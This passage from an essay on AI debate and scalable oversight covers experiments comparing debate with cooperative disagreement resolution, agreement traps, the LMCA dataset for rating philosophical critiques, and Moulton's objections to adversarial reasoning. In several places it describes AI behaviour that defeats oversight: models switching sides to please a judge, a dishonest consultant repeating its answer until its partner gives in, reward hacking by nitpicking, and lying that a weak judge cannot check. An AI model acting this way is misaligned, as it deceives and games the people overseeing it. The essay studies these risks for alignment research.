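4. They stop if they agree, and otherwise go on to the next turn.

The judge reads the discussion only after it ends, then gives a final answer. Jiang and colleagues adapted the idea of a crux from Double Crux, a technique for people who disagree.

Suppose one consultant recommends a drug for a patient and the other advises against it. They may find they agree about her illness and how well the drug works, and disagree only about whether it will damage her kidneys. If they settle that question, one of them can change its answer. If they can't, the judge has only that question to consider instead of the whole treatment plan.

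A discussion can end with the consultants agreeing on the right answer, agreeing on a wrong one, or still disagreeing after the last turn. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. In the debate they used for comparison, each consultant had to defend its first answer to the end, so the consultants could not agree.

Chen and colleagues proposed another collaborative protocol in 2025, in which several AI systems work together to detect errors. Jiang and colleagues focus more on what happens afterward, when two systems have different answers and the judge can't choose between them without help.

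### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from three difficult collections, two of them at graduate level and one, Humanity's Last Exam, harder still. They kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at first, which left 620 instances. They tested two pairs of consultants and two weak judges on each collection, so there were 12 conditions. These were the average accuracies:

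| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions, and in eight of them by more than chance would readily explain. In most conditions one consultant was right much more often than the other, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions chosen so that the two were right about equally often. Disagreement resolution then beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions.

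Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but debate did very badly. One of the consultants' two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%, and judges who read five turns of debate did no better. They did better when the consultants argued separately, without replying to each other. Jiang and colleagues write that discussion generally beats independent advice, but debate did so in only four conditions, compared with nine for disagreement resolution.

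The better consultant alone also did slightly better than disagreement resolution on average. Someone would need to know which consultant was better to use this, but they could find out beforehand by testing both on other questions with known answers. Results differed greatly between the pairs. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking were more accurate together than either was alone. Claude Sonnet 4, however, was right 64.4% of the time by itself, while the judges were right only 56.5% of the time after it had talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o switched to the other answer in 86% of its decisions, so the result depended largely on whether Claude kept its answer when it was right.

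### When is debate better?

Jiang and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain these results. Leaving out the rare cases in which the judge rejects what the consultants say, it is:

accuracy = share of true agreements + (share of unresolved cases × judge's chance of choosing correctly)

Agreement traps add nothing to the judge's accuracy, because the judge accepts the wrong answer. Suppose that 66% of discussions end in a true agreement, 30% in an agreement trap and 4% without agreement, and that the judge guesses when the consultants disagree. The judge's accuracy is then 0.66 + (0.04 × 0.5) = 0.68, or 68%. In a debate the consultants always disagree, so the same judge would guess every time and score only 50%.

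Now suppose that the judge picks the right answer 80% of the time when she reads two opposing arguments. Debate is then right 80% of the time, but disagreement resolution is still right only about 69% of the time, because the consultants usually agree and she rarely has to choose. According to the formula, debate is better whenever the judge is right more often when choosing between opposing arguments than the consultants are when they agree. In this example, 66 of every 96 agreements are true, so the judge has to be right more than about 69% of the time for debate to be better.

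The experiment fits this pattern. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 percentage points higher than debate with the weakest of the three judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a good judge can learn something from the conflict itself.

They also prove that disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate if the judge is weak enough and the consultants are well calibrated, meaning that they are confident when they end up with the right answer and doubtful when they don't. They measure calibration by β, the average squared gap between a consultant's confidence in the right answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the consultant finally chose that answer and 0 if it didn't. They show that each consultant ends up wrong at most 4β of the time, so both are right at least 1 − 8β of the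 time.

The theorem describes a situation in which cooperation must win, but it can't explain why cooperation won in this experiment. For 1 − 8β to exceed the 50% that a guessing judge scores in a debate, β has to be below 1/16, or 0.0625. The consultants could report only high, medium or low confidence, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would therefore score (1 − 0.75)², which is exactly 1/16. The lowest average in the experiment was 0.068, for cases where a consultant switched to the right answer.

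### Agreement traps

The consultants reached agreement in 607 of the discussions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. Since the judge was right in only about 63% of all cases, roughly a third of the discussions must have ended in an agreement trap, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in nearly all of them. Jiang and colleagues say the judge's role is to verify what the consultants agree on. In practice, the judge hardly verified anything and the consultants chose the answer, which defeats much of the purpose of oversight.

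AI systems can talk each other into mistakes for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a case in which copies of one small model exchanged solutions to a mathematics problem, and more of them had the wrong answer afterward. The wrong solutions were longer, and the suggested explanation is that long, mistaken reasoning took up most of what the copies read. This is only one example, but it suggests that a consultant that reads a long and confident argument may mistake its length for quality.

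Carro and colleagues found something similar among AI judges. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the verdict after a debate, and the judges seem to have followed the majority. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to it only 17.7% of the time.

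Variety helped in panels of seven judges based on different models and given different personas. Outnumbered judges gave in only 11.1% of the time when they were right, and corrected themselves 27.8% of the time when they were wrong. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. So a group of AI systems may be safer from agreement traps if its members don't all make the same mistakes. But variety can't be enough, since Jiang and colleagues also paired different models and still found many traps.

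Human judges were no more accurate after discussing a debate in small groups (62.2%) than before (63.0%). Combining their separate verdicts, with more weight for the more confident judges, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

### What if one of the systems is dishonest?

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest system, but they don't test this, and it seems doubtful. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest consultant only has to repeat its answer until its partner gives in, which a partner as accommodating as GPT-4o usually would. In a debate, the honest system has to keep objecting, and a competent judge may notice that it is right. Irving and colleagues wanted debate to protect against lying systems, and an experiment with honest systems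 can't show that this protection is unnecessary.

Jiang and colleagues also did not train any models. They asked existing models to cooperate or to compete, and the models did so. Bob's history as an Honest Broker suggests that models may stop following such instructions if training rewards something else. A developer who wanted to train systems in disagreement resolution would have to decide what to reward. If the consultants were rewarded for agreeing, they would presumably learn to agree, whether or not the answer was right.

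Elasky and colleagues suggest a partial solution for their version of debate. The proposer and critic would gain or lose points when they disagree, earn nothing when they agree, and both lose points if they agree on something wrong. This would discourage agreement traps, but only where someone can discover that the agreed answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues tried a less competitive game in which debates could end in a draw, and in early tests it worked no better than having no critic.

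If both systems are sincere and the judge is weak, the evidence so far favours letting them revise their positions. That evidence comes mainly from one experiment with models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. The case for keeping the systems on opposing sides is stronger if the judge is good at weighing arguments or if one system might be lying, though nobody has yet compared the two methods using systems trained to deceive.

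All these tasks have known answers. The programs pass or fail their tests, and the mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions have correct answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no such answer exists, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Jiang and colleagues could identify agreement traps only because they had the answers. If two systems agreed on a philosophical question, nobody would have a known answer to check their agreement against.

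## How is AI reasoning judged when there is no answer key?

Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but even a utilitarian can admit that some objections to it are better than others. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of conceptual arguments on this observation. They collected positions on conceptual questions and critiques of each position, and rated the critiques by hand. Researchers can then have an AI system rate the same critiques and check how closely its ratings match the human ones.

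### Rating objections instead of conclusions

The project rests on two theses. The first is that people can evaluate arguments about conceptual questions, and that they disagree less about the arguments than about the conclusions. Evaluating an argument is easier if they know the surrounding arguments and theories, and sometimes if they consider one quality at a time. The second thesis is that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

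Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, which says roughly that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley, even to save five others, so consequences don't seem to be all that matters. Or he could object that if the universe already contains infinite happiness, no act can increase the total.

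Both are sensible objections if Alice hasn't already answered them. The first is more central to her view, but it relies on an intuition she may not share. The second is harder to dispute, though it would be almost irrelevant if she had said she was only discussing finite cases. People can accept all this and still disagree about utilitarianism.

Cooper and colleagues support the first thesis by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and that textbooks concentrate on teaching arguments. For the second, they say that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. This shows that the method is popular, but not that it works, and the dataset doesn't test whether it does. Every major moral theory faces strong objections, so someone who knew exactly how good each objection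 was would still have to decide which theory survives them best.

### What the raters score

The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and students' coursework. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Each critique receives seven scores between 0 and 1:

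- Centrality is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the proportion that contributes nothing to the criticism.
- Single issue is whether the critique makes one objection or several independent ones.
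- Overall is how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far a critique refutes the whole position. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, that either would prove Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. If X is false, Z is only 50% likely, which is a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critic only half refutes X, the strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding to reach the overall score. The stopped-clock example would presumably score close to 1 as a critique of the claim that knowledge is justified true belief.

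Raters often can't tell how to divide the credit between centrality and strength. For example, a critic might say that a voting system is bad because it fails a test the critic calls vital, when the test doesn't matter much. This could be a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product of the two when they compare raters or score models.

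Other rules stop critics from winning with weak objections. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critique gains no strength from saying that most philosophers reject a view, or from making a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it already.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can prove what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to bridge this gap between "is" and "ought":

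1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The premises seem to be facts about Aunt Dahlia, the conclusion is a moral claim, and the reasoning is valid.

According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports a belief. It could be true even if Bertie had no obligations, just as it can be true that a child believes in unicorns even though there are none. Three raters gave this critique 1 for centrality, because the argument would fail if the critique were right. They gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, and 0, 0 and 0.05 overall.

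According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise. The argument works only if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1 overall.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a score of 0.9. The model noted that the premise describes a belief, but then decided that it "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. The mistake is easy to make because both critiques reject the argument and say it has a hidden "ought". Someone who only checked whether a critic reached the right verdict couldn't tell the two critiques apart.

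The raters may have been slightly too generous to the second critique. A defender could reply that the second premise isn't a moral claim in itself, because it bears on morality only if Aunt Dahlia has moral beliefs. This reply may fail, but a strength of 1 is supposed to mean a complete refutation.

### How far the raters agree

Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings and is the only rater for most critiques, so a model's score depends largely on how often it agrees with her. Other researchers have begun to use the dataset similarly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, compares models with a single reference rater on up to 747 critiques.

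Some evidence suggests that her ratings aren't just personal taste. Three colleagues each rated between 103 and 209 of the same critiques. On a weighted combination of the seven scores, their ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on average. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from her by 0.204 to 0.211, so her colleagues agreed with her somewhat more than the model did.

Cooper and colleagues also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of the critiques independently, and two others rated some. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. They differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5 differed from that average by 0.169.

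The raters' agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can talk each other into a shared mistake and each person's ratings count towards the average. The best support for the first thesis is a single critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on, even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

Most large disagreements were about what a position or critique meant, or how much detail a critic has to provide. After the discussion, only three differences of more than 0.3 remained. One was about interpretation. Another concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores for this objection ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposed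 forced relocation would already have taken that right into account.

The third case is more worrying for the method. The position was that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can reduce it. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government had removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found this intuition.

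People who find the argument compelling are also likely to reject the position, so in this case agreeing about the argument was hardly easier than agreeing about the conclusion. Many philosophical counterexamples rely on intuitions of this kind. For example, someone who thinks that a man looking at a real barn among painted barn fronts knows it is a barn would presumably give that counterexample a low score.

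Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments can greatly reduce subjectivity but not eliminate it. This seems fair for their own group, but they are collaborators with similar interests, and they acknowledge that other raters might have reached different results. Raters as different as a Thomist, a Marxist and a decision theorist might agree much less.

### How well AI models judge arguments

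Cooper and colleagues compare models on pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that prefers the worse critique is penalized by the difference between Cooper's ratings, so if she gave one critique 0.9 and the other 0.2, the penalty is 0.7. The penalty is small if she rated the two almost equally, and there is none if the model gets the order right.

Random scores produced an average loss of 0.173. Since random scores get about half the comparisons wrong, a model that got every one wrong would have a loss of about 0.35. GPT-5 had the lowest loss, at 0.080. The older GPT-4o had a loss of 0.146, and a few small models did no better than chance.

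Extra "thinking", in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train such thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. However, they prompted every model to think step by step, so the models without extra thinking still reasoned in their replies, and the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless for judging arguments.

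These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it had to give a number straight away. The results suggest that models have improved and that some reasoning helps, but the test was small and may not have used the same critiques, so the comparison with GPT-5 is rough.

The dataset has also grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, and is now called LMCA. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. One measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The other consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Consistency is a useful check where there is no answer key, but a model can be consistently wrong. In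 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 91 on the index and 85 on LMCA, because human ratings are noisy. They loosely expect models to start approaching the LMCA limit in about a year.

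A model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The test can therefore show that a model is approaching the experts' level, but not that it has surpassed it, which is a serious limitation for scalable oversight.

Models can also do well or badly for superficial reasons. The long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote are almost always strong, and model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well just by recognising who wrote what. Some models instead overrate model-written critiques. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an open model called Qwen 3.6-27B gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of equally poor human-written ones.

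After further training on expert ratings, the model no longer scored any of these critiques so highly. It kept most of its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just memorised their phrasing. The researchers hope to use judges like this to train other models to reason better. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem, and their worry seems justified given the critic that learned to win mathematics debates by nitpicking.

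### What the format rewards

Each item in the dataset attacks one position. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, critiques try to refute the original position "as fully as possible". A critic gets no separate credit for repairing the position, proposing a better one or connecting it to another subject. Suppose someone argues that AI systems might deceive their developers. If a critic explains why this is implausible and adds that biased AI is the real problem, the addition will normally count as dead weight.

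Dead weight doesn't include failed arguments or information that bears on whether the position is correct. So a critic could describe a rival theory without penalty if she used it to show where the position goes wrong, but describing it only because she found it more promising would probably lower her score. Moulton criticized a similar emphasis on refutation in philosophy.

Cooper and colleagues want people to judge arguments in context, but they also tell raters to read each position fairly literally. One of their examples is the claim that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. A critic who replies that this system elects more extreme candidates gets 0 for centrality, because nobody claimed it was better overall. This rule prevents critics from attacking things nobody said, but someone choosing a voting system would want to know about the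 extreme candidates.

The raters found that missing context caused many of their own disagreements. For example, one position compares choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment to deafening a newborn baby. The critic replies that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find this principle attractive, but philosophers have found serious problems with it. The critique seems fairly strong to a rater who ignores these problems and weaker to one who considers them. A longer position text could have addressed them in advance.

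Researchers have also tried other formats. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) test whether models can reconstruct a moral argument instead of attacking one. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B faced experienced human debaters in 100 debates, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2% of the time, so it did about as well with an audience as its opponents did, but an audience can prefer the worse argument.

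### Debates about moral choices

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* describes an experiment on debates about subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue.

The researchers first asked four models what they would do in each of 300 cases. They kept the 145 cases in which rewording the question changed no model's answer, and treated each model's answer as its belief. This is a rough measure, as they acknowledge, since a model can repeat an answer for many reasons.

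Researchers asked AI models which side of a debate they would prefer to defend, and described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's belief. If a model put duty before revenge, for example, they told it that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. A system that can choose its side may therefore argue for what its audience wants to hear.

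In the debates, every model argued both sides against every other model. The judge, a weaker model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and didn't play the character described to the debaters. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. In the version where they took turns, speaking second gave a clear advantage in five of the six pairings.

Sincere debaters did better, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that many of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe or a personal trainer should invent qualifications, have fairly obvious answers. The models presumably believed that these things are wrong, and that side is easier to argue whatever one believes. The debate judge also chose the same side about 85% of the time in repeated debates on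 the same question, no matter who defended it, and the researchers suspect that its own beliefs played a large part.

Separating the effect of a debater's belief from the effect of a strong case would require questions on which the debaters disagree. If each model argued its own side better than its opponent did after they swapped sides, belief itself would seem to affect how well a model argues.

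If belief does matter, assigning sides has a drawback. When the researchers tested consultancy, the consultant won more often if its side matched its belief, whether or not it had chosen that side. So if two systems share a mistaken belief, the one assigned to defend the right answer will probably be less convincing. On a philosophical question, which has no answer key, researchers would see only that the shared belief won most of the debates.

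The researchers also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that a single model had written for both sides. GPT-5 usually preferred the arguments that went against that model's belief, and rated them as clearer and more relevant. Its preferences often conflicted with the results from the AI judge that decided the debates. The two judges were different models answering different questions, which could explain some of the conflict. Still, the conflict is a good reason not to treat a win as proof of a better argument. No experts rated these debates to establish which judge was right.

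## Which of Moulton's objections apply to AI debate?

Alignment researchers don't seem to have discussed Moulton's objections, so any claim about how far they apply to AI debate is an inference. Some clearly don't apply. For example, Moulton said that the adversary method is a poor way to convince an opponent, but an AI debater has no reason to convince its opponent, because only the judge's verdict affects its reward. Socrates, by contrast, wanted to change the mind of the person he was questioning.

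Having a judge may even give AI debate an advantage over a philosophy seminar. Moulton complained that philosophers test every argument against an imagined opponent and ignore the reasoning people use "to convince the indifferent or the uncommitted". A debater can offer an undecided judge ordinary reasons that a determined opponent would reject.

AI systems also have no careers or reputations to lose. Losing debates doesn't make them leave the profession or stop speaking up, so the objection about harm to participants doesn't apply. But judges still reward some ways of speaking over others, and training would spread the ones they reward.

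AI debate also loses the exploratory side of discussion. In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell, who worked with Irving on debate, noted that people in a discussion often learn from each other and adjust their answers. She didn't expect this in AI debates.

### Claims judged one at a time

Irving told Quanta Magazine that successive arguments in a debate effectively break a question into smaller components that people can judge. Moulton thought adversarial criticism went wrong by breaking questions up in this way, because most claims belong to a system of ideas. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper on how AI systems should represent human values, gives some support to her worry. It describes values as densely connected, so that each helps determine what the others are. For example, whether a blunt remark is unkind may depend on how much honesty friends owe each other.

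Defenders of debate can reply that the opponent could attack any claim, including a claim about how the parts fit together. This is a good reply to the charge that debate ignores everything except one claim. It is weaker when the debaters and the judge all share a premise, because attacking that premise wouldn't help either debater win.

Irving gives a more hopeful example in Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names, and applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A judge who had never asked whether she was biased might correct herself if a debater pointed out the bias. But this works because she already believes names shouldn't matter. If she thought they should, a debater who wanted to win wouldn't mention the bias.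 Moulton's objection therefore applies mainly to assumptions that everyone involved accepts, and philosophical questions often depend on these.

### Theories that survive because nobody refutes them

Moulton objected that sketchy theories survive because philosophers promise to fill in the details later. AI debaters would find this harder. Irving imagines a debater who claims that quantum computers can solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. The opponent asks for the algorithm, and Irving expects the debater to lose if it can only say that one might exist. A sketchy answer also has to beat a rival answer, so it can't win just by avoiding refutation.

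A judge could apply the same standard in philosophy, but if she penalized every missing detail, she would reject promising theories along with empty ones.

Precise general claims are a bigger problem. In another of Irving's examples, a debater says there are no black swans and adds that its opponent would have pointed to one if any existed. If the world contains a single black swan and the opponent can't find it, the debater wins with a false claim. Philosophers make many claims of this form, such as that all knowledge is justified true belief. So Moulton's objection mostly fails for vague theories, but it applies to precise ones when the opponent is too weak to find the counterexample.

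### Extreme opponents

Moulton thought the adversary method leads philosophers to spend their time on egoists and sceptics. Hicks adds that it leads them to treat practical questions as choices between mutually exclusive options, such as inviolable rights and maximum utility.

An AI debater that can choose its answer has no reason to choose an extreme one, because most judges would reject it. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, systems that had some information about the judge tended to choose the side the judge seemed likely to favour. Such systems seem more likely to give conventional answers than outlandish ones, which is a different problem from the one Moulton described. Her objection does apply when a researcher writes two opposed answers and assigns one to each system, but then the researcher has chosen the extremes.

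### Refuting without building

Moulton's complaint that counterexamples refute a position without building an alternative applies directly to versions of debate in which one system only criticises. For example, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment earned points when the judge rejected a solution, and never had to offer a better one.

Irving's reply relies on the original design, in which both systems give their own answers. Suppose someone wants the best possible book on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Each system writes a whole book, and then they debate which is better. If one book has a malicious argument buried in the middle, the rival only has to point to it. This gives each system a reason to write the best book it can, so the constructive work happens before the debate begins.

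Irving compares this to the board game Go. Each game has a winner and a loser, but over many games the players together discover better moves.

The reply works if the best book is also the hardest one to attack, which is doubtful in philosophy. An original book usually contains more disputable claims than a cautious survey of other people's views, so a system trained to win might write the survey. Moulton's objection is strongest here, because an opponent gives a system good reason to remove mistakes from its answer but much less reason to take risks that might lead to new ideas.

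### Confidence taken for correctness

Moulton's first objection was that people mistake aggression for competence. In AI debate, a judge who knows less than the debaters could similarly mistake confidence for correctness. If debaters win more often when they write "clearly" than when they write "on balance, I think", training will teach them to write "clearly".

There is little direct evidence on which of Moulton's objections apply to AI debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that models attacked their opponents more, and cited more evidence, when they argued against their own beliefs. So an aggressive style went with insincerity in this experiment, but the models won less often when they argued this way.

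Defenders of debate can say that an opponent will point out overconfidence, and that people can learn to be better judges. Askell suggests that whether this works depends on how good the judges already are. If they are rational and well-meaning enough, debate should strengthen those qualities, because they will accept correction when a debater points out a bias. If they fall below some threshold, the AI systems would learn to appeal to their worst qualities instead. She calls this speculative.

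Developers can find out whether confident systems are right more often on factual questions, but they can't on conceptual ones, so nothing corrects a judge of conceptual debates who keeps rewarding confidence. They could still give judges the same argument in a confident version and a hesitant one, and see whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict would show that the judge is responding to style. Burrow and Henning's work suggests varying more than confidence, since listeners may also respond to how deferential an argument sounds or whose manner of speaking it resembles.

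### What if the speaker isn't sincere?

The most important reply to all of Moulton's objections is that her alternatives are for people who want to know the answer, and developers can't assume that an AI system is trying to find it. Moulton suggests asking which premises would make an argument a good one. This is a generous way to read Descartes, but a judge who did it for a dishonest system would be making its lie more convincing. A dishonest system could also exploit her suggestion that some positions depend on experience, by citing experience that nobody else can examine.

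In a note, Moulton criticises John Rawls for saying that his theory of justice would gain nothing if the people choosing its principles cared about each other. She answers that people who care about others surely need different reasoning from people who don't. She is probably right, and complete egoists hardly exist. But a developer can't yet tell whether a new AI system is more like an egoist or a friend, and a method that works well with a friend could fail badly with an egoist.

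This defeats much of Moulton's case as an objection to using debate for oversight. She shows at most that opposition is a poor way for sincere people to do philosophy. A developer could agree and still choose a narrow method that catches lies over one that produces more ideas but misses lies.

How well debate exposes lies depends on what the judge can check. In Irving's account, the judge follows the argument until reaching "some ground fact that they can just look up". For example, if a debater gives a false definition of a technical term, the opponent points to Wikipedia and the debate ends.

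Philosophical arguments contain some facts of this kind. A judge can check whether Kant wrote a particular sentence, whether a study exists, whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether a debater has contradicted itself. But many philosophical arguments end in a judgment about a case, or about which of two considerations matters more. If Alice says that the man who sees the real barn among the painted fronts knows it is a barn, and Bob says he doesn't, neither can look up the answer. Alice may be saying what seems true to her or what she expects will win the debate, and Bob can't show which.

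Irving hoped that good enough interpretability techniques, which let people examine what happens inside an AI system, might one day let Bob point to evidence that Alice thought one thing and said another. He told the Future of Life Institute that without such techniques Bob's accusation isn't falsifiable, so Bob can't use it in a debate. In 2019 Irving said that nobody had solved this problem. The problem matters especially for philosophy, where a speaker's sincerity may be the only thing left to check. Kenton and colleagues leave debate training on "fuzzy" tasks to future work, although they think scalable oversight is most valuable for such tasks.

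The sincerity reply therefore justifies opposition for the parts of a philosophical argument that someone can check. Debate offers much less protection for the other parts, but so does cooperation, because a dishonest system can lie to a partner as easily as to an opponent about what it finds plausible.

### Debate as reflective equilibrium

Some alignment researchers defend debate by comparing it to reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure and continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

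Irving says that ideally we want the conclusion a person would reach after thinking about a question for a very long time and considering every counterargument. Nobody can think for that long, so he proposes debate as a practical substitute, in which the debaters pick out the arguments that matter most.

*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* applies this to a person's own moral views. Someone who would divert a runaway trolley onto one person, but wouldn't push a man in front of it, normally has to argue both sides in her head. Two AI systems could argue them for her with more information and rigour. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a looser comparison, likening red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to a stress test of whether the model's principles are coherent.

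If the comparison between debate and reflective equilibrium is right, it answers Moulton on her own terms, because reflective equilibrium ends with a whole system of ideas. But a single debate is only one step in that process. After a good counterexample, a person seeking equilibrium changes her principle and tests the new version, whereas a debate judge names a winner. The judge could change her mind and ask for another debate, and a long series of debates would come much closer to reflective equilibrium. Still, the debaters are rewarded for winning each debate, whether or not they help the judge find a principle she can keep.

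The comparison also assumes that reflection leads to a definite answer. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), theorists usually assume that some function encodes our true preferences, and that an AI can compute it easily but people can't. But a judge who heard the trolley arguments in a different order might settle on a different principle, and then no single function would give her true preference. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* accepts that there may be as many equilibria as people.

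Irving is also cautious about this. He wouldn't trust a process of reflection that advised humanity to lock in its present values on the grounds that they are so good. On questions where people disagree too much, he wants a debater to be able to win by admitting that nobody knows the answer yet.

### A constructed debate

An invented example can show what a debate between two answers leaves out. Alice and Bob debate the question "Should an AI system follow what people want now, or what they would want on reflection?" Alice has to defend the first answer and Bob the second.

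Bob describes a widower who comes home from his wife's funeral and tells his AI assistant to delete every photograph of her. Within a month he desperately wants them back, but Alice's system has already deleted them. Alice replies with the example of a devout man who asks his assistant to remind him to pray. The assistant predicts that he would lose his faith if he studied religion for ten years, so it stops reminding him. Bob says this prediction might be wrong. Alice answers that nobody could check it, so in practice the company that built the assistant would decide what the man really wants.

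Each debater has a good counterexample to the other's general claim. Both claims are false by the usual standard of the adversary method, but the judge has to choose one. If she chooses Alice's claim because she finds the second story more frightening, an assistant trained on her verdict would delete the photographs.

The debate also leaves out other questions. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard. If the widower asked the assistant to read his daughter's private letters, neither his present wish nor his considered one would settle whether it should. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) raises the concern that the rules people build into AI systems may give some people illegitimate authority over others. Even if Bob were right about what the devout man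 would want, one could still ask who gave the company the authority to act on it.

*Full-Stack Alignment* suggests a third answer, which is to accept a new value only if it is a demonstrable improvement on an old one. An assistant built on this idea might suggest that the widower keep the photographs somewhere he won't see them, and let him decide whether that is better. It could not simply obey him or act on a guess about him.

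Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each present a whole view. Alice's assistant follows instructions, but waits a week before doing anything irreversible and then asks again. Bob's assistant acts on a person's considered wishes only if that person has given permission in advance, and it also delays irreversible steps. Both assistants would keep the photographs for now and go on reminding the devout man to pray.

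Alice and Bob would still disagree about a gambler who told his assistant to block his bets, whatever he said later, and now orders it to stop blocking them. Alice's assistant would unblock them after a week, and Bob's would refuse. The judge now has to decide a much narrower question, whether people can bind their future selves. She can also see the drawbacks of each view in the other cases.

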